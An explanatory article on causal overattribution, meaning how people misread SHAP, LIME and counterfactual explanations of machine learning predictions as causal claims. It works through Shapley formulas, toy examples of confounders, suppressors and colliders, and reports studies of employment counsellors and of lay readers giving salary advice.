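# Causal overattribution: how people misread explanations of machine learning predictions, and what it does to their judgement

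## What explanation tools show and what causal overattribution means

Causal overattribution is the error of reading an explanation of a machine learning prediction and giving one input a larger part in causing the real outcome than the evidence supports. Readers see a short list of the inputs that influenced the prediction, and they often neglect causes that are not on it. The error matters most when a person makes the final decision on a case that a model has already scored, as a loan officer or an employment counsellor does.

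A predictive model is a function fitted to past cases. It takes in features, which are recorded facts about a case, such as a job seeker's age or education, and estimates a label, which is the outcome someone wants to predict. The model can use any pattern in the past cases that holds up well enough in new ones, whether or not the features cause the label.

### What the user sees

Suppose a man of 58 registers at a public employment office after losing his job. The counsellor runs the model, which rates him at "high risk" of long-term unemployment, meaning a year or more out of work against his will. A panel beside the rating lists factors marked as raising his risk: he is over 56, receives a social integration subsidy, left his last job by mutual agreement, and has a college education.

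The man is invented, but the screen is close to a real one. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that gave such a tool to counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union. Every counsellor saw a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, and some also saw six features. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the estimated probability most. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same trial, reports that the model had ninety-five features, so the screen left out at least eighty-nine in each case.

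The counsellors' six features came from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the prediction for a particular case among the features. If the average risk were 20 per cent and the man's score 70, the SHAP values of all his features, some positive and some negative, would add up to 50 points. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates variations on the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the attributions. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the features that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017)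 gives the example of a loan applicant who was turned down with an income of £30,000 but would have received the loan with an income of £45,000.

Each of these explanations describes the model. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual of this kind describes what a believer would have believed, and that anyone can state it without knowing of any causal relationship in the world. They give the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The trust would vanish if the trusted person had a different birthday, which is a true and useful fact about the one who trusts but not evidence for astrology.

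### Three questions in one "why"

A counsellor who asks why the man is at high risk may want to know what moved the model's output, what predicts long-term unemployment, or what causes it. "Because he is over 56" sounds like an answer to any of these questions, which is a large part of why people misread such explanations.

Even in a very simple model, the features that affect the output can differ from the features that predict the outcome. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. They then computed SHAP values in two ways. The version that breaks the statistical links between features gave body mass index no credit, as expected, because the model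 never received it. The version that keeps those links gave it some credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use. Neither result is a mistake. Chen and colleagues describe the choice as being true to the model or true to the data, and they think it should depend on the application.

Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. It relied partly on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, nearly all of them from the atheism group. The word affected the classifier's output and predicted the label within that collection, but there is no reason to expect it to predict the label elsewhere.

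The most important step here is from prediction to causation. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a company that wants to know which subscribers will renew. Customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, so the model is right to use bug reports to predict renewal. But because Dillon and colleagues wrote the simulation, they also know the causal effects. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal less likely, so adding bugs would lose the company subscribers. Bug reports predict renewal because customers who need the product use it heavily, run into more bugs and bother to report them, and these customers renew because they need the product.

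Sometimes an explanation lists an effect of the predicted condition rather than a cause. Ribeiro and colleagues introduce LIME with an example in which a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction. Sneezing is good evidence of flu, but doctors are unlikely to mistake it for a cause because they know that flu causes sneezing. The counsellor looking at "over 56" knows much less about how age relates to the outcome. Employers may be turning older applicants away, or age may be associated with a declining trade or poor health. The same entry could appear on the panel in each case.

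An explanation can sometimes support a causal answer. If a bank lends strictly by its model, whatever moved the model's output toward refusal caused the refusal, and an applicant who wants to know what to change needs that information. For this use, Chen and colleagues recommend attributions that are true to the model. But the explanation does not support the claim that a low income would have made the applicant default. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that most of these methods compute associations, that the associations become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions and even more rarely satisfy them.

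Loftus, Bynum and colleagues write in their lecture slides, *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, that "explaining a model is not the same as explaining the world". Trained researchers also confuse the two. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to produce explanations. Of these, 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, typically that some feature had a positive or negative "impact" on the outcome. The relationship that Ragodos and colleagues have in mind is a marginal effect, which they treat as descriptive unless further assumptions hold, so their count doesn't show how many papers also drew causal conclusions.

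### Where the term comes from

The phrase "causal overattribution" comes from the 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues, who use it more narrowly than the words suggest. People have prior beliefs about how features relate to the outcome, and an explanation shows them a handful of those features. If one of them moves the prediction in the opposite direction from what they expect, the conflict stands out. In the employment service, the model associated college education with higher risk, while the counsellors seemed to regard it as protective. The conflict draws a counsellor's attention to the degree and away from other things they might have weighed. Wan and colleagues argue that this diversion "leads to causal overattribution".

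Wan and colleagues offer no formal definition of causal overattribution and no scale for measuring it. They recorded how accurate the counsellors' final assessments were and how confident the counsellors felt, and they propose overattribution as an explanation of how the counsellors reached those judgements. Conflict is important in that explanation because it makes the feature salient, but overattribution could also occur without it. Readers could give too much weight to a feature they fully expected to see, simply because it was one of six on a screen.

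The word "attribution" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. In machine learning, a feature attribution is a computed number. *Explainable AI* (2017) explains that attribution theory in psychology is the study of how people assign causes to events. "Overattribution" uses the psychological sense, so the error is in the reader's judgement, and the number on the screen may be correct.

Reading an attribution as a causal effect is a wider error that people might easily call by the same name. Wan and colleagues (2022) write that the explanation describes the algorithm, but users easily mistake it for an explanation of some process in the real world. A user who sees that "56+" raised the model's estimate can then come to believe that being over 56 causes long-term unemployment, which may or may not be true. "Causal reading" is a better name for this error, because it concerns what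 the reader thinks the number describes, while overattribution concerns how much weight a feature ends up with.

People can read an explanation causally even when it does not draw their attention away from other factors. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people about nine factors that might go with a higher salary, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. Participants considered one factor at a time, and those who received explanations got the same form of counterfactual sentence for each, so no factor was emphasized over the rest. The questions separated prediction from causation, for example by distinguishing whether people who rent penthouses tend to earn more from whether a friend should rent one in the hope of a raise. Participants who had read the counterfactuals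 were more willing to recommend such steps than those who had seen only the prediction.

A causal reading can be correct. In the subscription simulation, the state of the regional economy is unrelated to the other features, and its attributions closely follow its true causal effect. Someone who read them as causal effects would be right in this case, although that reading isn't justified in general.

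In the reverse case, an explanation skews someone's judgement even though they read it correctly. A counsellor might know that the panel describes the model and treat none of it as evidence about the labour market. Seeing "college education" on the screen could still remind her of graduates she has placed, so that she spends less time on the man's years in a shrinking industry. Her picture of what is keeping him out of work would then be lopsided. To document such a case, researchers would have to measure separately what she thought the panel meant and how much weight she gave each fact about him.

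### Errors that look similar

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when there was good reason to reject it. Causal overattribution can lead people to reject an output they had good reason to accept, because a reader focused on one feature may decide that the model is wrong. In the employment service, most of the loss in accuracy that Wan and colleagues linked to displaying the conflicting feature came from cases where counsellors changed the model's high-risk rating. Training people to be more suspicious of the model might therefore reduce over-reliance but leave overattribution unchanged or make it worse.

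Confirmation bias is closer to causal overattribution. Wan and colleagues define it, as psychologists commonly do, as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In their example, two job applicants have equally good predicted performance, but the explanation attributes one prediction to a PhD and the other to an online course certificate. An employer who already thinks PhDs make good employees will feel surer about the first applicant. Here the explanation agrees with the employer's belief and strengthens it, whereas the 2023 account of overattribution begins with an explanation that contradicts the user's belief. Both involve a causal reading, because a list of features can confirm or contradict someone's view of the world only if that person takes the list to be about the world.

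Some explanations mislead because they misdescribe the model, but an accurate explanation can mislead too. Misdescription is a current concern. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement reflects different definitions of importance, so it does not show that one of the two explanations must be wrong.

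Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied text classifiers in which one component selects some words and a second predicts from those words alone. Highlighting the selected words is a faithful explanation by the usual standard, because the second component receives no other text. But the pattern of selection, such as where in the text the highlights fall, can reveal the answer by itself, even though a reader naturally assumes that the meaning of the words drove the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier the pattern with the words removed, and for one system it recovered the decision on film reviews 69 per cent of the time, against 50 by chance. They note that this does not prove the system relied on the pattern, but it does mean that faithfulness, as researchers had defined it, does not guarantee that readers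 will understand what they see. Similarly, readers can overattribute causality to an exact SHAP value as easily as to a rough one.

### From a number to a decision

An attribution can do harm only after several steps. A method computes a number for each feature, and the software displays a few of them. The counsellor mistakes these numbers for facts about unemployment, when they are facts about the model. She concentrates on the displayed features and thinks less about the others. She then changes her belief about what is keeping this man out of work, or holds it more firmly against what the panel seems to imply. Finally, she keeps the model's rating or overrides it.

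No step guarantees the next, and some can be skipped, since attention can distort a judgement without any causal reading. Studies also tend to observe only part of the sequence. Wan and colleagues knew what was on the screen and could check each decision against what later happened to the job seeker, but they had to infer everything in between. Tešić and Hahn measured what people would recommend, but had no real salary to check the advice against. People can revise a causal belief and still make the same decision. They can also decide worse for reasons unrelated to causes. Wan and colleagues mention one such reason, the mental effort of coping with a conflict between the panel and one's own view.

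## Why a feature attribution is not a causal effect

The number behind an entry such as "over 56" comes from a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members, and the winnings are the model's prediction for one case minus its average prediction. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

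Here d is the number of features, S is any set of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the prediction someone would expect if they knew only the values of the features in S. The second bracket is therefore how much that expectation changes when they also learn the value of feature i.

That amount depends on S. A man's age may shift the expected risk a great deal on its own, but hardly at all once S includes the length of his career. The first bracket determines how much each S counts. (An exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6.) Sarpong and Commey explain this weight as the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, the members of S, and no others, arrive before i. With two features, the share of feature 1 is the average of what it adds when it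 comes first and when it comes second.

Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties. The shares add up to the whole, members who always contribute the same amount get the same share, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. These properties are reasonable for dividing money, but they have nothing to do with causes. The formula also doesn't include the real outcome, so an analyst with a fitted model and a file of features could compute every attribution without learning what happened to any of the job seekers.

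The employment service's model had ninety-five features, so there are about 2 × 10²⁸ sets S for each feature. Software therefore samples the sets or, for models built from decision trees, uses a shortcut based on the trees' structure. The problems described below would remain even if the attributions were calculated exactly.

### The linear case and the baseline

The formula is easiest to follow when the model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, and when the features are statistically independent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that the attribution is then

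φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

or the coefficient times the distance between this person's value and the average value. Without the value of feature i, the best guess puts the average in its place. Once the value is known, it replaces the average, and nothing else in the sum moves, because independent features carry no information about each other. The difference is the same for every S, so averaging over the sets does not change it.

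Suppose a linear model adds 0.8 percentage points of risk for each year of age, and job seekers are 45 on average. For the 58-year-old man, the attribution for age is 0.8 × 13, or 10.4 points. For a 45-year-old man it is zero, although the model adds the same 0.8 points per year for both. Even if 0.8 points were the true causal effect of each year, the 10.4 points would be the effect of being 58 rather than 45. A reader who wanted to know the effect of one more year would need the coefficient, which the panel does not show.

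The method here uses the average prediction as its baseline and measures everything from it. A different baseline can move credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both features are 0 in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If the first is 1 and the second is 0, the second gets all of it. Both attributions are correct because they compare the same prediction with different baselines.

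A positive attribution does not mean that more of the feature would raise the model's output. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model gives the score 2 − (x − 1)², and x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the average score 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the attribution of x is +2. This is the highest score the model can give, so any change in x would lower it, but someone who sees the positive attribution might well try to raise x.

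### Filling in the missing features

To compute v(S), the software has to fill in values for the features outside S. Conditional averaging draws them from people who share the known values. For the man of 58, these are other people aged 58, most of whom have long careers behind them. The alternative, averaging by intervention on the model's inputs, sets age to 58 and draws the other features from the whole population, as if they were unrelated to age, so some of the resulting "people" will be 58 with a single year of work experience.

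Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional average but approximated it by the marginal average, which is much easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal average should have been the definition. The paper treats a model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so they should keep their ordinary distribution. Conditional averaging can credit a feature that the model ignores, as happened with body mass index in the study by Chen and colleagues.

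Kumar and colleagues find problems with both kinds of averaging. Conditional averaging requires estimating how every possible set of features relates to the rest, and these relationships may not be part of the model being explained. Averaging by intervention feeds the model cases that cannot exist. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, for example, nearly every artificial case will break that rule. The model was not trained on such cases, yet its outputs for them are used to calculate the attribution. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on artificial ones, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

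The word "interventional" can encourage a causal reading, although the intervention only changes an input value given to the model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that the word became the name for explanations that are causal about the prediction algorithm and ignore causal relationships between the features in the real world.

### A perfect prediction without a causal effect

Suppose a cook wants to know how much flour is in a bowl without emptying it. The cook knows the bowl's weight, and a scale shows the combined weight of the bowl and flour. Let Y be the weight of the flour and N the weight of the bowl, each in grams above or below its average, with Y and N independent. The model's inputs are the scale reading, X₁ = Y + N, and the bowl's weight, X₂ = N. The model X₁ − X₂ predicts the flour's weight perfectly.

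On one occasion there are 3 grams more flour than average, and the bowl is 2 grams heavier than average. So Y = 3, N = 2, X₁ = 5 and X₂ = 2. Averaging by intervention gives these values of v(S):

| Features known | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| X₁ only | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| X₂ only | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Both | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The attribution of each feature is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

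φ₁ = ½ (5 − 0) + ½ (3 − (−2)) = 5

φ₂ = ½ (−2 − 0) + ½ (3 − 5) = −2

The two attributions add up to the prediction of 3, as they should. Someone who read them as causal effects would conclude that the heavy bowl had removed 2 grams of flour. But changing either feature doesn't change the amount of flour. Pressing a thumb on the scale raises X₁ but adds no flour. Moving the flour to a heavier bowl raises X₁ and X₂ together, so even the prediction stays the same. The prediction falls only if someone raises the figure entered for the bowl without changing the scale reading, and the attribution of −2 correctly describes that change.

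The bowl's weight does not even predict the amount of flour, since the two are independent. It helps the model only because subtracting it from the scale reading leaves the weight of the flour. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same construction and shows that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give suppressors a role. In the flour example, the smallest change that lowers the prediction from 3 to 0 sets both features to 3.5, so a counterfactual explanation would include a heavier bowl.

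Conditional averaging doesn't solve this. If Y and N are normally distributed with equal variances, it attributes 2.75 to the scale reading and 0.25 to the bowl, so the bowl's attribution changes sign. Someone who sees a total 5 grams above average expects the bowl to account for 2.5 of them, so learning that it accounts for only 2 raises their estimate of the flour's weight. The attribution now describes what an observer would infer, but it still doesn't show what would happen with a different bowl.

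*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model will then use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual, so age can receive a sizeable attribution even though older patients are no more likely to have the disease.

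### A cause and its exact copy

In the flour example, neither feature is a cause. Attributions can also misrepresent a real cause when another feature carries the same information. Suppose a model predicts whether a lamp is lit, and the lamp is lit only when its switch is on, which is half the time. The model uses two features: the switch position, recorded as 1 for on and 0 for off, and a log that always matches it. When the lamp is lit, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, leaving a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

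Under conditional averaging, either feature alone determines the prediction, so whichever comes first gets all the credit and each ends up with 0.25. Janzing and colleagues object to conditional averaging because it gives this result even if the model never uses the second feature. Both values are also wrong as statements about the lamp, because turning off the switch puts out the light, whereas altering the log does nothing.

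Averaging by intervention gives attributions that depend on which feature the model uses. If the model uses only the switch, the switch gets 0.5 and the log gets 0. These values are reversed if it uses only the log, and each feature gets 0.25 if it averages the two. All three models predict perfectly, and no amount of data of this kind could show which feature is the cause.

Kumar and colleagues show that under conditional averaging, counting two identical features separately rather than as one can also change a third feature's share of the attribution, although the predictions stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two features that are strongly correlated rather than identical, with equal causal effects and the same position in the causal structure. For any model that ranks one above the other, there is a second model with the same error that ranks them in the opposite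 order. Two teams could therefore fit equally good models to such data and show their users opposite rankings.

### Four structures that separate prediction from causation

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. In the subscription simulation by Dillon and colleagues, one confounder is customers' need for the product, which the simulated company doesn't record. This need makes customers who report more bugs appear more likely to renew. It also confounds the effect of discounts. Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less, so the model associates discounts with leaving, even though a discount makes renewal slightly more likely.

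Confounders can also mislead when they are in the data. In the simulation, advertising has no effect on renewal, but the company advertises more to heavy users and recently upgraded customers, who are more likely to renew anyway. The fitting procedure favours simple models, and using advertising as a proxy for both causes is simpler than using the two separately. Advertising therefore receives a positive attribution. An apparent benefit from bugs would look suspicious, but few managers would question one from advertising because they expect advertising to work.

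In **reverse causation**, the feature is an effect of the outcome, as sneezing is an effect of flu. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from CHAI, a British research hub on healthcare AI, gives the hypothetical example of a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with an explanation that lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. Low blood pressure is a useful warning because sepsis causes it. Raising the patient's blood pressure may be urgent, and it would lower the model's risk estimate, but it would not remove the infection.

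Fraud detection has the same problem, because some of the best signs of fraud, such as a locked account, come after it. *Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025) simulates fraud, credit risk and share returns with known causes, and reports that consequences of fraud often received substantial attributions. Yet on average across the three simulations, 98 per cent of the features that SHAP ranked highest were true causes. A list of attributions can be a good guide to causes in some settings, but a reader cannot tell from the list alone which settings those are.

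**Mediation.** A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. In the subscription simulation, sales calls lead to other interactions with the customer, and these make renewal more likely. Because the model receives both features, the attributions assign most of this shared effect to the interactions and understate the effect of sales calls. When Dillon and colleagues fitted a model to sales calls alone, its attributions came closer to the true effect.

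*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a small numerical example, a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. For a prediction of Y that is 0.5 above the average, SHAP attributes 0.25 each to X and M, although setting X alone would raise the expected outcome by the full 0.5. When M is predicted from X and Y instead, SHAP attributes about 0.19 of the 0.5 to Y, even though Y is an effect of M. A variant that uses the causal graph still attributes 0.125 to Y.

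**Collider bias.** A collider is a variable with two causes. Even if the causes are unrelated, they become related once someone knows the collider's value. Martin and Haufe (2026) illustrate this in *cc-Shapley* with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Carbohydrates in the breakfast raise blood glucose, and so does diabetes. The size of the breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes, but in their simulation large breakfasts receive negative attributions, as if they protected against the disease.

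This is because a large breakfast is another possible explanation for a high glucose reading. In Martin and Haufe's equation, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfasts average 60 units of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 25. A patient with a reading of 130 and an average breakfast has about a 21 per cent probability of diabetes. With the same reading and 85 units of carbohydrate, the probability is about 0.5 per cent. A doctor should use the size of the breakfast to interpret the test, but eating a larger breakfast would not make the patient less likely to have diabetes. The flour example has the same structure, with the scale reading as the collider.

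Martin and Haufe conclude that correcting such attributions requires some knowledge of how the data arose, since observations alone do not generally reveal causal structure. In their example, everyone already knows that one breakfast does not prevent diabetes, but a counsellor who sees "college education" among the factors that raise a man's risk does not have that certainty about education's effect.

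### Causal claims about the model

Attributions can still reasonably be called causal if the claim is about the model's output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true feature, such as a man's age, from the input the algorithm receives, such as the number in the age field. That number is a cause of the output, however age and unemployment are related. An analyst can change it, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Nothing confounds this experiment, because she sets the inputs herself.

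Some methods are built on this definition. *ShapeX* (2025) explains classifications of time series by dividing each series into segments. It proves that, under assumptions borrowed from causal inference, a segment's Shapley value equals the average effect that including the segment has on the model's output. ReX, a tool for image classifiers, looks for parts of an image that are sufficient to produce the classification. In one example from CHAI, the model correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, and ReX highlights the patient's eyeball. Learning that the eyeball caused the classification is valuable because it exposes a flaw in the model, but nobody would infer that the eyeball caused the tumour.

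CHAI does not call SHAP and LIME causal, even for claims about the model. This conflicts with Janzing and colleagues' position, though the disagreement is partly over what counts as a causal explanation. ReX identifies parts of an input that are sufficient for one result, while SHAP averages over many interventions on the inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one input and leaving the rest alone is only one term in that average. In a linear model all the terms are equal, so the attribution equals the change in the output when the input moves from its average to its actual value. In other models the attribution may not match the effect of any single change. The causal interpretation also depends on averaging by intervention, because conditional averaging can credit an input that has no effect on the output.

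Even a correct causal claim about the model can be hard to use. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex as evidence of how well someone will work. Or it may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature, as the cook uses the bowl's weight, which would make its output less dependent on sex. An auditor would judge these two uses very differently but could not tell them apart from the attribute's weight alone.

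### When the causal reading would be right

What would have to be true for a model's dependence on a feature to reveal a cause in the world? Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, answer this for a simpler quantity than a SHAP value. They take the predicted probability with a feature present, subtract the probability with it absent, hold all the other features fixed, and average the difference over the data. They prove that the result is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, under these assumptions:

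- The model reproduces the probability of the outcome, given the features, precisely.
- The data include every relevant variable.
- No feature is a consequence of the outcome.
- The statistical dependences in the data match the causal structure, so that no causal link is hidden by a coincidence such as two effects cancelling out.

Each of the earlier examples violates at least one of these assumptions. The attribution to bug reports is misleading because the customer's need is missing from the data. Advertising gets credit because the fitted model is only approximately right. The flour, sepsis and breakfast examples all include a consequence of the outcome among the features. The lamp's log violates the last assumption because one feature is an exact copy of the other, so the two can't be separated statistically.

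Cheng and colleagues can relax the requirement that nothing is missing from the data. An unrecorded direct cause is less of a problem if the data contain something that affects it or results from it. If employers turn older applicants away out of prejudice, for instance, the employment service has no record of the prejudice, but age can stand in for it. Stand-ins make false positives possible, though tests of statistical independence can remove some of them. If an unrecorded direct cause has no stand-in, Cheng and colleagues rule out a causal interpretation. Ninety-five features are unlikely to reflect everything that keeps people out of work.

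These conditions concern whether a feature is a direct cause, but they do not make its attribution equal to the full effect of changing it, as the sales calls show. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* gives a standard condition for measuring a full effect, the back-door criterion. The analysis must adjust for variables that block every path in the causal diagram that connects the feature to the outcome and starts with an arrow into the feature. It must not adjust for anything the feature affects. An explanation panel takes all its numbers from one model, which adjusts each feature for all the others. If one feature affects another, as education presumably affects the kind of job a person last held, the panel generally cannot show the full effect of both.

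The conditions are easiest to meet when a feature is independent of everything else that matters, like the regional economy in the subscription simulation. Dillon and colleagues write that such independence is uncommon in nature but that experiments can create it. If the company assigned discounts by lottery, customers' need could no longer influence which discount they got. In an accurate linear model, the discount's coefficient would then be the effect of one more unit of discount, and its attribution would be the effect of this customer's discount compared with the average one.

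## How readers move from the model to the world

Someone looking at an explanation panel can seldom check whether the conditions for a causal reading hold, so they have to rely on the words around the list of features. A word like "because" doesn't help, since English uses it for both evidence and causes. People say both "it must have rained because the street is wet" and "the street is wet because it rained." Listeners can tell the two uses apart because they already know that rain makes streets wet.

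### How wording invites the step

Leaving out one word can turn a statement about a model into a statement about the world. Ragodos and colleagues, in a revised version of their review of business research, illustrate this with simulated data about people who may download an app. A SHAP plot supports the statement that greater peer influence goes with a higher predicted likelihood of downloading the app. Without the word "predicted", the statement is about what people do. Typical wording in the papers they reviewed goes further, describing a positive SHAP value as a sign that a variable has "a facilitative effect" on the outcome.

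Sarpong and Commey list three similar statements that appear in published applied papers. The first is that a feature caused the prediction, which is at least a claim about the model. The second is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, which is false even for a simple linear model, as the example of the 58-year-old man's age showed. The third is that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which is a claim about the world and doesn't mention the model.

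Counterfactual explanations are even closer to ordinary causal language, because people often say what caused something by saying what would have happened otherwise. Tešić and Hahn describe earlier research in which people judged the case of a runner who took a painkiller for a sprained ankle, became tired as a side effect and lost the race. People blamed the painkiller more when they knew the runner could have taken an alternative without side effects, and less when the alternative would also have caused tiredness. The explanation "If Tom had earned £30,000, the system would have offered him a loan" has the same grammatical form as such statements, and it includes something Tom could change.

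Developers now also use language models to turn attributions into prose. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) contrasts a written list of SHAP contributions with a narrative, which connects the features into an account of why the model made its prediction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which software ranks the SHAP values by size and passes the largest to a language model. The paper's definition of a narrative includes cause-and-effect relationships between the features and the model's decision. Such a story can be accurate, but the reader has to remember that the effect is a number the model produced, not a person's debts or health. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) lists confusing attribution with causal inference among the risks of these generated texts.

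### The salary experiments

In the first of Tešić and Hahn's salary experiments, 93 native English speakers in the UK and Ireland imagined that a friend called Tom had asked them for advice on getting a higher salary. They considered nine factors: education, working in the private or public sector, hours of sleep, a smart watch, an office plant, expensive haircuts, expensive clothes, several skiing trips a year and a rented penthouse. Tešić and Hahn chose some factors that would seem to cause a high salary, such as an advanced degree, some that would seem irrelevant, such as the plant, and some that would seem to result from one, such as the penthouse.

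Each person was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The 30 people in the control group read nothing about AI. The 31 in the prediction group read that an AI system used these factors to predict whether someone earned at least £30,000, roughly the UK median, and that it predicted a lower salary for Tom. The 32 in the explanation group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned a plant.

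Everyone then answered the same questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. For the office plant, the expectation question was whether employees who have one also tend to have a higher salary, which is a matter of prediction. Participants also rated their confidence in that answer. The action question was whether they would recommend that Tom buy an office plant in the hope of increasing his salary. Tešić and Hahn used answers to the action question to measure causal belief.

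Participants who had read the explanations were more willing to recommend the actions than participants in either of the other groups. Those who learned only the prediction did not differ detectably from the control group in their recommendations. Both AI groups had higher expectations than the control group, but the explanation group did not differ significantly from the prediction group. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed people's causal beliefs, and that this was not simply because people had come to see the factors as better predictors.

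The explanations affected recommendations mainly for the less plausible factors, where a causal reading was least likely to be right. For an advanced degree and the employment sector, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). People already thought these steps worth recommending, so an explanation could not raise their ratings much. For the other seven factors taken together, the groups differed significantly (p < 0.001).

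Tešić and Hahn repeated the comparison in a second experiment with 271 new participants. It mainly tested a corrective note, but three of its six groups, with about 45 people each, repeated the first experiment with the same materials and no note. The table gives the p-values for both experiments. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

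| Groups compared | Expectation, first experiment | Recommendation, first experiment | Expectation, second experiment | Recommendation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and control | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Explanation and control | 0.002 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Explanation and prediction | 0.36 | < 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The explanation group was again the most willing to recommend action, but this time the prediction alone also raised people's willingness. (The paper's text gives p = 0.02 for this increase, whereas its results table gives that value for the difference between explanation and prediction. Both differences are significant either way.) So people may read a model causally even without a counterfactual sentence. Hearing that an AI system uses office plants to predict salaries may be enough to make some people view buying a plant more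 favourably.

Tešić and Hahn report a small effect in the first experiment, with group membership accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in recommendations. The usual formula gives this figure if the test counted all 837 ratings, nine from each person, as separate observations, but about 28 per cent if it counted the 93 people instead. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so nine of them are weaker evidence than single ratings from nine people, and the reported p-values are probably too low. The replication makes chance a less likely explanation, but it has the same problem if its analysis worked in the same way.

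The p-values of 0.36 and 0.31 also don't establish that the explanations left expectations unchanged. The experiment detected no difference, but it could have missed a small one. To show that explanations affected recommendations more than they affected expectations, Tešić and Hahn would have needed to compare the two changes directly.

### Does a recommendation reveal a causal belief?

Asking people to rate advice is a good way to measure causal belief, because buying a plant "in the hope of" a higher salary makes sense only if the plant might raise the salary. The question also avoids the word "cause", which people may understand in different ways. Participants did distinguish advice from prediction. They tended to expect that people who rent penthouses earn more, but gave low ratings to the advice that Tom should rent one.

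But advice also depends on what an action costs. Someone who sees almost no chance that a plant would help might still recommend one, because plants are cheap. For some factors, the question told participants to assume that Tom had the necessary time and money. This stops people from rejecting a degree merely because it is expensive, but it also means a weaker belief is enough to justify recommending it. A rating of 40 therefore cannot be read as a 40 per cent belief that the step would work. Costs are less of a problem for comparisons between groups, since everyone considered the same actions.

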